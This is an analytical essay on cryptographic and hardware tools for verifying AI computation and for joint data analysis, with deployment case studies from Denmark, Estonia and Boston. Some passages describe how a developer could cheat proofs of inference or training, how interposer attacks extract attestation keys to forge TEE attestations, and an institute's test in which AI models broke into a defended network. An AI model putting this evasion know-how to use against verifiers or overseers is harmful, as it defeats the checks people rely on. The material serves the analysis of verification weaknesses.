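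Checking a proof takes much less computation. Many of these systems use the 1992 sumcheck protocol. Each round of the protocol halves the problem, so a checker can confirm a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds.

Two systems from late 2026 are considerably faster than zkLLM. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a run of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) through a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one chip. A proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same version of the model, depending on the length of the text, and about 90 times as long as running an ordinary 8-bit version on SGLang, a fast open-source program for serving models. The 4,096-token proof cost 6.4 cents at rental prices. Xia and colleagues list a similar speed from the company Attestable, which reports 53 tokens per second for a model of about the same size.

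Anthropic's system, FlashProve, handles a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives nearly the same range, 70 to 95. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, whereas about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal them all, so Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

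Using cryptographic proofs for occasional checks on a model's answers is no longer "egregiously expensive", as IFP once described such proofs for AI. If an inspector demanded a proof for one answer in 1,000, the company's computing costs would rise by between 5 and 10 per cent.

These proofs cover only an exact whole-number version of the model, because the results of ordinary AI arithmetic vary slightly with the software and the order of operations. Solberg found that this version preferred the same next token as the original 86 per cent of the time, so a company would have to either serve the altered model to its customers or prove something about a model they are not using. Xia and colleagues also point out that a company could choose weights that make a large model do only the work of a small one. The proof would still pass, because the company would have run exactly the model it committed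 to.

Proofs still take too much computation to use on every training step. An inspector could instead have the developer commit to every step and then ask for proofs of a few, chosen at random. Suppose a run has a million steps and each proof takes as much computation as 10,000 of them. If the developer has falsified a tenth of the steps, 29 proofs give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one and add 29 per cent to the run's computation. If the developer has falsified only one step in a hundred, the same chance takes about 300 proofs, which need three times as much computation as the training. The real figures could be worse, since the measurements come from low-rank fine-tuning rather than from training a whole model.

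Sampling can also reduce the computation needed to check a single answer. Song proposes that a company commit to everything the model computed and then prove 105 randomly chosen pieces in each of three categories. If half of the work in a category is wrong, the chance that all 105 checks miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, a company would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of escaping detection. However, a company could get just under half of the work wrong every time without breaking the rule. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth requires 691 samples per category and about 6.6 times as much proving. Song's prototype is still slow. Even with fewer samples, it took 450 seconds on a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

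*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a far faster check. The company commits to all of the model's intermediate values, which takes about six milliseconds, and opens only those along a path through the network. By comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds for a model with seven billion weights. But a path covers a tiny part of the computation, so the check may miss a small change. The company also has to reveal the weights along the path.

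### Homomorphic encryption and trusted hardware

Homomorphic encryption uses a lot of computing resources, largely because encrypted data takes up so much space. In CKKS, a scheme that suits AI because it handles approximate decimal numbers, each encrypted message is a pair of polynomials. If each polynomial has 65,536 coefficients of 1,500 bits, the pair takes up about 25 megabytes. It can hold 32,768 numbers, which would need only 64 kilobytes unencrypted at 16 bits each, so the data grows almost 400-fold before any computation begins. Multiplying encrypted numbers also uses up some of the message's capacity for further computation, so the server has to refresh it regularly, a slow step called bootstrapping.

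*AscendFHE* (2026) reports encrypted runs of several models, the largest with eight billion weights, on a Huawei AI chip. The new software made bootstrapping 4.6 times as fast as an earlier program adapted to the same chip, but it made whole runs only 1.6 to 2 times as fast. Both comparisons are between encrypted versions, so they do not show how much slower encrypted runs are than unencrypted ones.

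Designers have also proposed dedicated chips, such as F1, that speed up the transforms used to multiply encrypted numbers. Their benefit depends on how much of the total time those operations take. In one measurement that *AscendFHE* cites, multiplying encrypted numbers took about a third of the time for a small image-recognition model, so a chip that did this instantly would make the whole run only 1.5 times as fast. Xia and colleagues find the same problem with accelerators for zero-knowledge proofs. One design made the sumcheck part eight times as fast but the whole proof at most 1.6 times as fast. They add that proof systems change so quickly that a specialised chip may be obsolete before it ships.

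TEEs require much less extra computation, because the chip does its ordinary arithmetic on decrypted data. Most of the extra work is encrypting what enters and leaves. Xia and colleagues cite a system in which a company commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and a TEE later repeats a random sample of the work. The system added 11 to 36 per cent to training. For a model with 14 billion weights, it also had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

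| Method | What it checks | Cost relative to plain computation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Xia and colleagues) | One fine-tuning step | 5,000 to 11,100 times |
| zkLLM (Xia and colleagues) | One layer of a model | 249 to 341 times |
| FlashProve (Song) | By default, the next token after a text of 1,024 tokens | 71 to 93 times |
| Sable (Solberg) | A whole text of 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | 41 to 50 times, or about 90 against an 8-bit version on SGLang |
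| Commitments with checks in a TEE (Xia and colleagues) | A random sample of fine-tuning | 1.11 to 1.36 times |

The systems prove different things and use different baselines, so small differences in their overhead mean little, but the gap between the TEE and the proofs is too large for this to explain. Checking training with the TEE requires trusting the chip maker and adds an overhead of about a third. The proofs require trusting only mathematics, but their overhead is dozens of times the original computation for an answer and thousands of times for a training step.

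### Where the savings came from

Saravanan attributes most of Meta's improvement to ordinary optimisation. The first trial was a rough combination of existing software libraries, which his team then spent years improving. One problem was how to divide a large dataset among several machines without any part revealing who was in it. Smart, speaking about MPC in general, credits better mathematics, better implementation, and faster computers and networks. Baron emphasises networks. In a DARPA experiment, ten mobile phones worked out the best place for their owners to meet without revealing where anyone was, and he thinks mobile bandwidth mattered even more than the phones' computing power. Saravanan, Smart and Baron do not credit AI for any of this progress.

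The causes are harder to separate for zero-knowledge proofs. Solberg calculates that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per weight and token. Sable runs on a newer chip with 3.5 times as many processing cores, which also run faster. If proving time falls in proportion to the number of cores, the extra cores account for a factor of 3.5, which leaves a factor of 11 to 18. Some of that comes from Sable not keeping the weights secret. But FlashProve keeps them secret and is about as fast as Sable by the same measure, so secrecy cannot explain most of the difference.

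Much of the saving probably comes from mathematics. Sable uses 31-bit numbers instead of 256-bit ones, and a chip can multiply 31-bit numbers in one step. But small numbers create the same kind of problem as in the salary example, where the modulus had to be larger than the total. Sable's arithmetic wraps round at a modulus of about 2.1 billion, so a prover could change a value by exactly the modulus and still satisfy the equations. Solberg had to add conditions proving that no value gets large enough to wrap.

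Engineering also sped up proofs. Solberg saved much of the time by stopping the AI chip from waiting for the main processor. Recording the work for one layer and replaying it for the others cut a full proof from 133 seconds to 106. Xia and colleagues made four sensible changes to zkLLM, but the proving time only fell from 29.1 seconds to 29.0, because some changes slowed it down almost as much as others sped it up.

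AI has begun to contribute to this work. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, reports for the Chinese news site DoNews that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did most of the complex work on FlashProve, including much of the programming, testing, checking and writing. More than 95 per cent of the project's files are mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Several human cryptographers also worked on FlashProve, and its methods build on decades of earlier research.

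This is some evidence that AI can speed up the building of tools that contain no AI. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in crediting Claude, and without a similar project by human programmers alone, it is unclear how much time the model saved. It is also unclear whether Claude found any of the ideas that made proving more efficient. Most of Meta's savings came before AI models could do much of this work, so people could make large savings without AI. But we can't infer from them how long the remaining savings would take with AI's help.

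### Attacks on attestation

In autumn 2025 academics published three attacks on the TEEs of Intel and AMD, the two main makers of server processors. The attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven, one of the two universities behind Battering RAM, says the interposer for that attack cost less than 50 euros. The one for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000.

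WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a weakness in how these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone who watches the traffic can therefore build a dictionary and work out some of the data, much as a rival could guess a sealed bid that had no random number mixed in. Battering RAM instead alters the signals between the processor and the memory to reach data that should be off limits.

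TEE.fail is the most serious attack for attestation. The Hacker News reports that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. An attacker with such a key can falsely attest, with a valid signature, that the agreed code is running in a TEE. The attacker can then read the other party's data and return false results.

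The attack also undermines the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that Nvidia's attestation depends on a TEE in the server's main processor. By breaking that TEE, the researchers could run AI work without protection while the attestation still appeared valid.

*TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel considers physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of its products' protections. AMD gave the same answer and said it had no plans to mitigate them. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's description of its H100 chip also excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks".

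This position is reasonable for many cloud customers. A hospital that rents a server mainly wants protection from hackers and other customers, who cannot physically open the machine. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. KU Leuven notes that data-centre maintenance staff or a government could gain the necessary physical access, but most firms may be willing to accept that risk.

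It is much less reasonable when the party being inspected owns the machine. A government that promises not to train a certain kind of model has physical access to its own data centres and far more than $1,000 to spend. It could extract the key from one server and use it to sign false statements about the work that server was doing. The other government would check the signature against the chip maker's certificate and find nothing wrong. The maker could cancel a stolen key if it learned of the theft, but KU Leuven says Battering RAM can leave no trace.

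Better software is unlikely to solve this. The Leuven team published an earlier attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD fixed it with software updates. Battering RAM works despite those fixes because the weakness is in the hardware design. TEE.fail suggests some software countermeasures but says they are likely to be expensive. IFP, which wants new verification chips for AI, proposes an enclosure that would erase the chip's secrets if it detected tampering, but somebody would have to develop and install it.

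In November 2026, Song and Xia and colleagues still objected that TEEs require trust in the chip vendor. For rivals who want to monitor each other's machines, secure hardware is therefore a more obvious bottleneck than AI. Intel and AMD have designed their products for customers who do not need protection from physical attack, but a government or a large group of buyers could pay for a stricter standard.

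The parties could also change who has physical access. Two firms could put the server in a locked room that neither can enter without the other, or in the building of a third party that both trust. This would make existing TEEs more useful for negotiations and data sharing, where one machine may be enough. Restricting access would be far harder for AI verification, which may involve thousands of chips in the owner's data centres.

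### AI that can break into networks

The attacks of 2025 required people with soldering equipment, but AI also threatens coordination tools by making it cheaper to break into the software and networks around them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The network had strong defences and no planted weaknesses, and the models did original security research to get in. The median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the more recent of the two. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

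The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with alert security staff would be harder to break into. But progress has been fast. A model first took over the institute's small, weakly defended test network only in April 2026.

The result does not show that AI can defeat a TEE, because the target was a company network and TEEs are designed to protect data even when an attacker controls the surrounding computer. A model operating over a network also could not insert an interposer, though it might help a person design one.

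The test matters more for the rest of the system. An agreed program inside a TEE may contain a mistake that lets an attacker extract data, and a model capable of original security research might find that mistake. An intruder who stole the chip maker's certification keys could also make false statements look valid without touching any machine.

MPC has a similar weakness in the servers that hold the shares. Attacking the networks of all three servers in the salary example would cost about $500 at the test's median price. The organisations running the servers could make this harder by using different software and security teams, so that one flaw would not expose all three.

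Zero-knowledge proofs need no secret hardware, but the programs that produce and check them can contain mistakes. In the public version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested, someone could change the model's weights and the proof would still pass, because the code did not connect the proof to those weights. A cheating company could use a capable model to search for such mistakes.

The same ability is useful to defenders. Anthropic's team supplied computer-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but only tested the programs that carry it out. If AI makes those programs easier to verify, this kind of attack will become harder. Security will then depend largely on how quickly defenders can repair the flaws that a model finds. A company can often fix a faulty proof program in days, but a flaw in the memory encryption of installed chips may remain until someone replaces the chips.

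## Records of tools in use

The best-documented uses of MPC are an auction in Denmark, a study of government records in Estonia and a survey of wages in Boston. None involved AI, and all three used forms of secret sharing, a technique that was already decades old. Their histories are therefore good evidence of what can hold a coordination tool back other than limited AI capability.

### The Danish sugar-beet auction

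Danisco was the only company in Denmark that processed sugar beets. Farmers' contracts entitled them to deliver a certain amount to it, but for a long time they could not sell those rights. The first obstacle to a market was contractual. According to the Danish Competition Authority's *Structural agreement concerning sugar beets* (2003), an agreement between Danisco and the growers' association tied the rights to the land and banned growers from trading them. The Danish Competition Council struck down a one-year exception to the ban because it favoured growers in some regions. A new agreement then let all growers lease rights from one another in 2004 and 2005, according to the Authority's *Danisco and Danish Sugar-Beet Growers agreed upon a new agreement* (2004).

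The European Union drastically cut its support for sugar beets, and beet contracts urgently needed to move to the farms where the crop was most profitable. Farmers could already trade these contracts, but mostly by negotiating one to one. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe the solution, a nationwide double auction, in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*. Each farmer states how much he would buy or sell at each possible price, and the auctioneer finds the price at which supply meets demand.

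No single auctioneer was acceptable. Danisco could have used the bids, which reveal a farmer's productivity and finances, against farmers when it renegotiated their contracts. The growers' association could not run the auction without Danisco, which administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts. A consultancy would have been expensive, and both sides would still have had to agree on its security rules. Instead, Danisco, the association and a publicly funded research project each ran one of three multiparty computation (MPC) servers.

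The auction took place on 14 January 2008 with 1,229 bidders. Each bid listed a quantity for each of 4,000 prices. The servers added up their shares to get hidden totals, then compared supply with demand at the middle price. If demand was greater, the right price had to be higher, so they next tried the middle of the upper half. Twelve comparisons are enough for 4,000 prices, because 2¹² = 4,096. The servers could safely publish the result of each comparison, since anyone could infer it from the final price. Bidders traded about 25,000 tons of production rights. *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* (Talviste, 2015) reports that the computation took about half an hour.

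The researchers considered a simpler method, in which one party shuffles the encrypted bids and another decrypts them without knowing whose they are. They rejected it because even anonymous bids would have shown how much farmers wanted to trade at other prices, and a monopolist could use that information when setting its terms.

It is less clear how much the cryptography mattered to the people who adopted it. Bogetoft and colleagues admit that a major attraction was a cheap electronic exchange, "secure or not". In their survey, 78 per cent of farmers agreed that keeping bids confidential was important. The organisers also avoided a long argument about who could see the bids and who would be liable for a leak. But the research project did the work for free, so the auction is not a fair test of whether MPC was cheaper than a consultancy.

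Antonsen writes in *From theory to reality* that the auction ran every year until 2015, "when it was no longer needed". The piece was written for Partisia, a company that one of the auction's cryptographers co-founded. Antonsen does not explain why the need ended, but eight years is a long time for a system to last when two organisations with opposed interests have to run it together.

### Estonia's tax and education records

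Estonian universities suspected that IT students were dropping out because companies hired them too early. Of the students who enrolled in IT courses from 2006 to 2012, 43 per cent had quit by the end of 2012. The government could test the theory with the education ministry's records of who had enrolled and graduated and the tax board's records of who had earned wages. But data-protection law restricted the use of both, and tax-secrecy law stopped the tax board from sharing individuals' income records with researchers.

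The tax board's usual compromise was to release incomes only for groups of at least three people with matching characteristics. Researchers who tried this alongside the MPC study lost 10 to 30 per cent of the students from their data, with the highest losses among people with unusual backgrounds. The data owners had first wanted to apply the same rule to the tax records, which would have removed 84 to 97 per cent of them.

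*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how MPC made the full records usable. The ministry and the tax board split every value into three shares and sent one each to the state's information-system authority, the finance ministry's IT centre, and Cybernetica, the company that made the software. Analysts at a research centre could then send agreed queries and receive only statistics.

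Estonia's data protection inspectorate first had to consider whether the study was legal. The team sent it a description of the cryptography, a map of the process and a risk assessment, and met its officials. In January 2014 the inspectorate replied that the study needed no permission, because nobody would be processing personal data. This removed one legal barrier without a change in the law. Legal researchers at the University of Göttingen agreed, but warned that each new study would need its own check, because a badly chosen query could still reveal an individual.

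Real data reached the servers in March 2015, 13 months after the inspectorate's reply. In between, the finance ministry's IT centre reviewed the source code and tested the system on invented records. Its reviewers lacked the expertise to judge the cryptography, so they relied on published peer review. The parties also signed a contract that barred the three server hosts from colluding. They needed another contract for the one unencrypted step, in which the education ministry sent the tax board a list of students' ID numbers.

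Preparing more than ten million tax records and 600,000 education records took 16 days of computing, and mistakes in the analysts' scripts wasted another 14. One script counted a student's total income as zero if any entry was missing, so most students appeared to earn nothing. An analyst also mixed up the codes for students' status, and the wrong graphs looked plausible enough that nobody noticed until late in the study. There was not enough time to redo all the graphs before the hosts shut down the servers and deleted the data, as they had promised.

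The surviving results did not support the universities' theory. IT students on bachelor's courses worked no more than other students, although those on master's courses worked more.

A capable AI model might have saved some of this time by catching the errors in the scripts and giving the finance ministry's reviewers an opinion on the cryptography. The legal opinion and the contracts would have been harder to speed up, because officials had to understand a new method well enough to take responsibility for it.

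Estonia used the method again to study pupils with special educational needs. Cybernetica's *National special education data analysed securely* reports that the same research centre combined tax and education records to compare pupils' later employment. A commercial cloud provider hosted one of the servers, a first for the software according to *Sharemind®* (2017). But each study was a separate project, and the method did not become a routine service. A later project for Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, produced a full specification and a small prototype that Cybernetica describes as still awaiting deployment.

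### Two Estonian projects that went back to open data

In 2013 the Estonian tax board estimated that the country was losing more than 220 million euros a year in unpaid value-added tax. The government proposed that companies report their invoices, so software could match each firm's declared sales with its partners' declared purchases. Companies objected that a tax official could copy the database and take it to a job in the private sector. The president blocked the law, partly because it would create a database of "almost all of Estonia's business secrets".

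Cybernetica offered a version based on MPC. Shares of every invoice would go to the tax board, the traders' association and a registry agency. The three would compute a risk score for each company, and the tax board would see only the scores. In *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*, Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues report that developers without special training in cryptography built the prototype in three and a half person-months, and estimate that it could process a month of the country's invoices in ten days on hardware costing 20,000 euros.

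The tax board accepted that the system offered better security than existing technology. It was somewhat concerned about speed, since it already processed tax returns in three days, but not much about the cost of the hardware. Its risk analysts objected most to the transparency. In ordinary MPC, every server needs the instructions for the computation, so the tax board would have had to show its fraud-detection methods to the traders' association, whose members it was investigating. Meanwhile, the government revised the law to give companies more time to adapt, and the president did not block it. The tax board then built an unencrypted system.

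A better tool might have changed this outcome. Cryptographers know how to hide the method as well as the data, but this takes much more computation. The problem was therefore partly technical, but it wasn't a lack of AI. The tax board also lost its main reason to compromise once the law entitled it to the raw invoices.

In the other, smaller project, Estonia's IT industry association decided in 2010 to collect figures such as profits, exports and labour costs from its members, so that each could compare itself with the rest. Three member companies hosted the MPC servers. Talviste notes that, for lack of resources, one person administered all three servers and could have recombined the shares. The association used the system twice in 2011. Its board then decided it did not need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method.

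### The Boston wage-gap study

In 2013 Boston's city government wanted to measure how much less women and ethnic minorities in the area earned. Census figures relied on self-reports, and the city wanted employers' payroll records. It gave the job to the Boston Women's Workforce Council, and more than 100 employers supported the effort. The work then stalled for over a year. Employers feared that their payroll data could expose them to lawsuits or help competitors, and nobody wanted to hold the data for them. Even a local university that had agreed to do the study would not accept liability for a leak.

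Researchers at Boston University heard about the problem and proposed MPC. The version they built is simpler than the three-server example in the first section. Suppose two companies pay women 52 and 38 in total. They add random numbers, 871 and 406, to these totals and send the results, 923 and 444, to the university. They send only the random numbers to another organisation, which adds them up and sends the university the sum, 1,277. The university subtracts this from 923 + 444 = 1,367 and gets 90, the correct total. The university cannot work out what either company pays unless it colludes with the other organisation.

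The project took two years from conception to deployment, and most of the difficulty was not mathematical. The researchers met technology chiefs, personnel managers and lawyers from the main employers, often with only a whiteboard, to explain how a company could contribute a number without revealing it. Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024), in *PETs in Practice*, found that the most expensive part was the time spent adopting the system and dealing with the people involved. The university supplied software engineers at a reduced rate.

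These conversations also changed the design. Many employers could not install new software, so the researchers built a web page that looked like a spreadsheet. Companies worked to different schedules, so each could submit at any time during a period of about two weeks and resubmit to correct a mistake. Only the university had to stay online.

The researchers also chose a protocol that business leaders could understand, although more powerful ones were available. It assumes that the organisations running it will follow the rules and not collude. Himmelsbach and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable because collusion would ruin the reputations of the university and the council and expose both to lawsuits. Security therefore depends partly on law and reputation, as it did with the server hosts in Estonia.

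The first measurement, in 2016, covered 112,600 employees, about 11 per cent of the workforce in Greater Boston. The next year 114 employers took part, with almost 167,000 employees. Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) reports that more than 200 employers have signed up, and that the council's director credits the platform's security for their willingness to hand over data. The study was still running in 2025, when women earned 88 cents for every dollar men earned, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). In 2018 the researchers adapted the system to measure how much local firms spent with minority-owned businesses.

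The method has also spread to state government. A Massachusetts law of 2024 requires employers with 100 or more workers to submit wage data, and the state chose Boston University to build the platform. It is less clear how far the state had put the platform into use by mid-2025. The university's *From Data to Policy* (2025) calls it the "backbone of a statewide mandate", but its *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* says that statewide deployment would come "soon" and that reports on wages were still in progress. The first statewide report covered the make-up of the workforce. Although the law required employers to submit data and the tool had already been tested, Mayank Varia, who led the cryptographic work, estimates in Boston University's *How BU’s Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable* that only 30 to 40 per cent of employers took part in the first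 year.

The Boston case most clearly supports part (a) of the claim. The computation is addition, and the obstacles were fear of liability and unfamiliarity with the method. An AI model could now write the web page in a day and explain the protocol to each lawyer individually. It is hard to say how much of the two years that would save, because the lawyers also had to trust whoever explained it.

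### Tools that one company can adopt

The biggest commercial use of MPC is protecting the secret keys that companies use to sign payments, software and other messages. This use involves no agreement between rivals. If a key sits on one server, an attacker who breaks into that server can steal it. MPC lets several servers hold shares of the key and sign messages together without ever assembling it.

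A toy version of RSA, a common signature scheme, shows how this works. The public modulus is 33 and the secret key is 7. To sign the message 2, the owner computes 2⁷ = 128 and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. The key can also be split between two servers as 3 and 4. One computes 2³ = 8 and the other computes 2⁴ = 16. Their product is again 128, so the signature is the same. Anyone can check it with the public key, 3, because dividing 29³ by 33 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message.

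The servers can also change their shares regularly, for example from 3 and 4 to 1 and 6. A thief who stole the first server's old share and the second server's new one would have 3 and 6, which add up to the wrong key. Talviste describes a company, Dyadic, that was selling this kind of protection by 2014. In the 2023 ACM Queue discussion, Smart said there were "loads of commercial deployments" of such systems. An industry group for MPC had nearly 60 members by then, including Google and Salesforce.

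Key splitting is easy to adopt because it produces an ordinary signature, so the company's customers and banks do not have to install anything or even know about it. For the same reason, its use is only weak evidence that MPC can help rivals make agreements.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is a similar case for attestation. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. A user's device sends a request only to a server that can attest that it is running software Apple has published for outside inspection. Apple designs the device, the server's chip and the software, so it did not need another company's consent. But users still have to trust Apple as both the chip maker and the owner of the data center, so the arrangement would not suit rival governments.

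AI was the reason Apple built the system. If phones could run the largest models, Apple would have had less need to convince users that its servers were safe. Better AI can therefore bring a coordination tool into use by creating demand for it, even when the tool's mechanism contains no AI.

Google's age checks fall between tools that one party can adopt alone and tools that several parties must adopt together. In 2025 Google added zero-knowledge proofs to its digital wallet, so that a person can prove to a website that they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth. It also published the code for others to use. Google could write the software alone, but the check also requires an authority that issues digital identity documents and a website that accepts the proof. Zero-knowledge proofs suit age checks because "born before this date" is an exact claim about a signed record.

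### Advertising measurement

Meta's projects show how adoption gets harder as more companies have to take part. Before it used MPC, Meta compared data with another company perhaps every six months, in an isolated computing environment, and each exercise could take several hours. Many other collaborations were impossible. Its first MPC project needed only Meta and one advertiser at a time, and by 2023 it was in early testing with a handful of advertisers.

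The second project began in 2020, when the World Federation of Advertisers, whose members include Unilever, Mastercard and Visa, complained that nobody could tell them how many people saw their ads. A person who saw the same ad on two platforms would count twice unless the platforms compared their records, and the companies involved would not share their data. By 2023 some of the largest advertisers were trying out prototypes.

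In the third and most ambitious project, Meta and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, proposed a common system for all browsers called interoperable private attribution. It would count the sales that followed from an ad anywhere on the web without letting any company track individual users. Google's Chrome team commented on the design, and Meta hoped that Apple and Microsoft would join and that the web's standards bodies would adopt it. According to ACM Queue, the system was still only a demonstration in 2023.

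The proposal did not become the common standard in that form. The standards group that took up the problem turned to a different design, in which the browser matches ads with sales on the user's device and outside servers only add up the results. This design sends much less private data through a joint computation. Google had built its own attribution system into Chrome, which it could do without any other browser maker, but it still needed the advertising industry to use the system. In October 2025 it announced that it would retire the system, citing low adoption, and keep working on a shared standard.

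### Adopting alone or together

One possible explanation for this record is that tools spread when one organisation can adopt them alone and stall when rivals must adopt them together.

| Use | Who had to take part | What had blocked the task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish beet auction | Danisco, the growers' association, a research project | No acceptable auctioneer | Ran yearly from 2008 to 2015 |
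| Estonian student study | Two data owners, three server hosts | Data-protection and tax-secrecy law | Finished in 2015; a second study followed |
| Estonian tax-fraud checks | Tax board, traders' association, registry agency | Companies' fear for business secrets | Prototype only; the tax board built an unencrypted system |
| Estonian industry figures | Members of one association | Confidential company data | Two rounds in 2011, then a more open method |
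| Boston wage study | A university, a council, employers one at a time | Confidentiality and liability | Still running in 2025; state adoption under way |
| Key splitting | One company | Risk of theft from a single server | Many commercial users by 2023 |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Users' distrust of remote servers | In service since 2024 |
| Age checks | Google, issuers of IDs, websites | Proof of age revealed identity | Available since 2025 |
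| Advertisers' audience counts | Advertisers and competing platforms | Companies would not share data | Prototypes in 2023 |
| Shared browser attribution | Browser makers and advertising companies | No private method across browsers | Demonstration in 2023; standards group chose another design |

Key splitting, Private Cloud Compute and the browser proposal fit this explanation, but the Danish and Boston systems do not. Both lasted for years, even though Danisco and the growers' association were on opposite sides of a negotiation and many Boston employers compete for the same staff. The Estonian industry association is a different kind of counterexample, because its members adopted MPC together without much trouble and then gave it up.

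The number of organisations that must change their systems before anyone benefits may matter more than whether they are rivals. In Denmark three organisations had to run servers, and the farmers only had to fill in a web form. In Boston an employer could join without waiting for any particular competitor, and a total covering 60 employers would already have been useful. A shared browser standard is much less useful until several browser makers and many advertising companies have built the same protocol.

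The adopters also had no easier way to get what they wanted. Danish farmers had no auctioneer, and Boston's council had no one willing to hold the data. The Estonian tax board and the industry association dropped MPC when they found they could get the data without encryption. A government that can spy to learn what it needs, or can refuse to be inspected, has less reason than a group of employers to accept a tool that also restricts its own behaviour.

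This revised explanation fits the ten cases partly because it comes from them. A fair test would apply it to new projects before anyone knew how they turned out.

The record gives some support to spending money on deployment. The projects in Denmark, Estonia and Boston relied on public money or a university's cheap labour for much of their work, including months of explanation that a commercial supplier might not have been able to charge for. But money would not have saved the tax-fraud system, because the tax board could afford the hardware but did not want to share control.

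### Projects that left no record

Successful projects are much more likely to leave a detailed account, and most accounts come from the systems' builders or their employers. The two Estonian failures are on record because the builders were researchers who published them. A company whose lawyers rejected MPC after one meeting would probably have published nothing. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2004 attempt to use MPC for an annual survey of American computer-science departments, which met resistance during deployment. There may have been many other such attempts, so the ten cases cannot show what share of projects succeed.

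The stakes were also modest in both cases. In Denmark, the three server operators did not seriously suspect one another of planning an attack, and the protocol did not protect against an operator who broke the rules. The Boston system also lacked this protection. A state that could gain a military advantage by cheating would put far more effort into cheating than a sugar company or a personnel department would.

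These cases are limited as evidence about AI mainly because every joint computation started from structured data. Beet quantities, invoices and wages all come as numbers, and the parties could write down in advance exactly what to compute. Nobody would have chosen MPC for messier problems, so the cases give little evidence about them.

In the design for the tax-fraud system, MPC would have added up the invoices and flagged companies whose figures did not match. A tax official would then have obtained each flagged company's detailed records and investigated it in the ordinary way. An innocent company with a clerical error would have lost its confidentiality at that point, because someone had to read the records to judge whether the mismatch was fraud.

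## What adopters and experts report, and the state of standards and law

The deployment records leave out people who rejected a coordination tool or never saw a use for one, but interviews can reach them. Researchers have also interviewed the cryptographers who build the tools and the people whose data would go into them.

### Possible users who saw no need

*Requirements specification based on the interviews* (2012), from the European MPC research project UaESMC, covers 24 face-to-face interviews in six countries. Fifteen of the interviewees worked in Estonia. Their fields included banking, defence, dairy products, official statistics and electricity trading. The researchers sent each of them 12 illustrated examples of MPC, then asked where it might help and what would stand in the way.

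Several saw no need for it. The dairy association's representative said that companies in such a small market already knew everything they wanted to know and were allowed to know. A representative of Nord Pool Spot, an electricity exchange, said that its clients trusted it to do the computation. A Swedish computer scientist thought that people could usually find a trusted third party, which would be simpler and more efficient. This is consistent with the Danish auction and the Boston wage study, where nobody suitable would act as one.

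Others described legal obstacles. A Swedish interviewee who worked with tax records said that the tax office may either release a figure or withhold it. The law had no provision for confirming only that someone's income exceeds a certain amount, which is the kind of answer MPC and zero-knowledge proofs provide. The interviewee expected an amendment to take years. In the dairy industry, the obstacle was competition law, which limits what rival companies may tell each other. These limits protect the public from cartels, so removing them would not necessarily be progress.

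Many analysts also wanted to see the data. Statistics Estonia's interviewee said the office needed a full view of its data to guarantee their quality, and a biomedical researcher said much the same about scientific analysis. *Secure multi-party data analysis* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2013) also found that potential users worried about how MPC would change their work. The researchers responded with a prototype that calculates statistics in the same way as popular packages such as R and SAS.

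The errors in the Estonian student study showed that familiar commands do not help an analyst notice a strange entry in data nobody can see. An AI model in a TEE could look for such entries and report them without revealing the rest of the data. Nobody had that option in 2012, so the interviewees could not have named the lack of it as the barrier.

Two interviewees with defence backgrounds described a use closer to agreements between states. Military and intelligence agencies want to share relevant information without sharing everything they know. But two other interviewees said certain state data must physically stay inside the country, and the biomedical researcher doubted that Estonia had three suitable organisations to host the servers. If two governments used MPC with servers on both sides of the border, each would have to let shares of its secrets leave the country.

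### "The technology works"

Joshua Baron, the former DARPA research manager, gives the most direct support for part (a) of the claim. He told ACM Queue in 2023 that "the technology works, and it's secure," and that the barriers to adopting MPC come down to "legal wrangling and the regulatory environment". His example was medicine, where many privacy rules predate practical MPC and fit it poorly, and where hospitals already have their own ways of protecting records.

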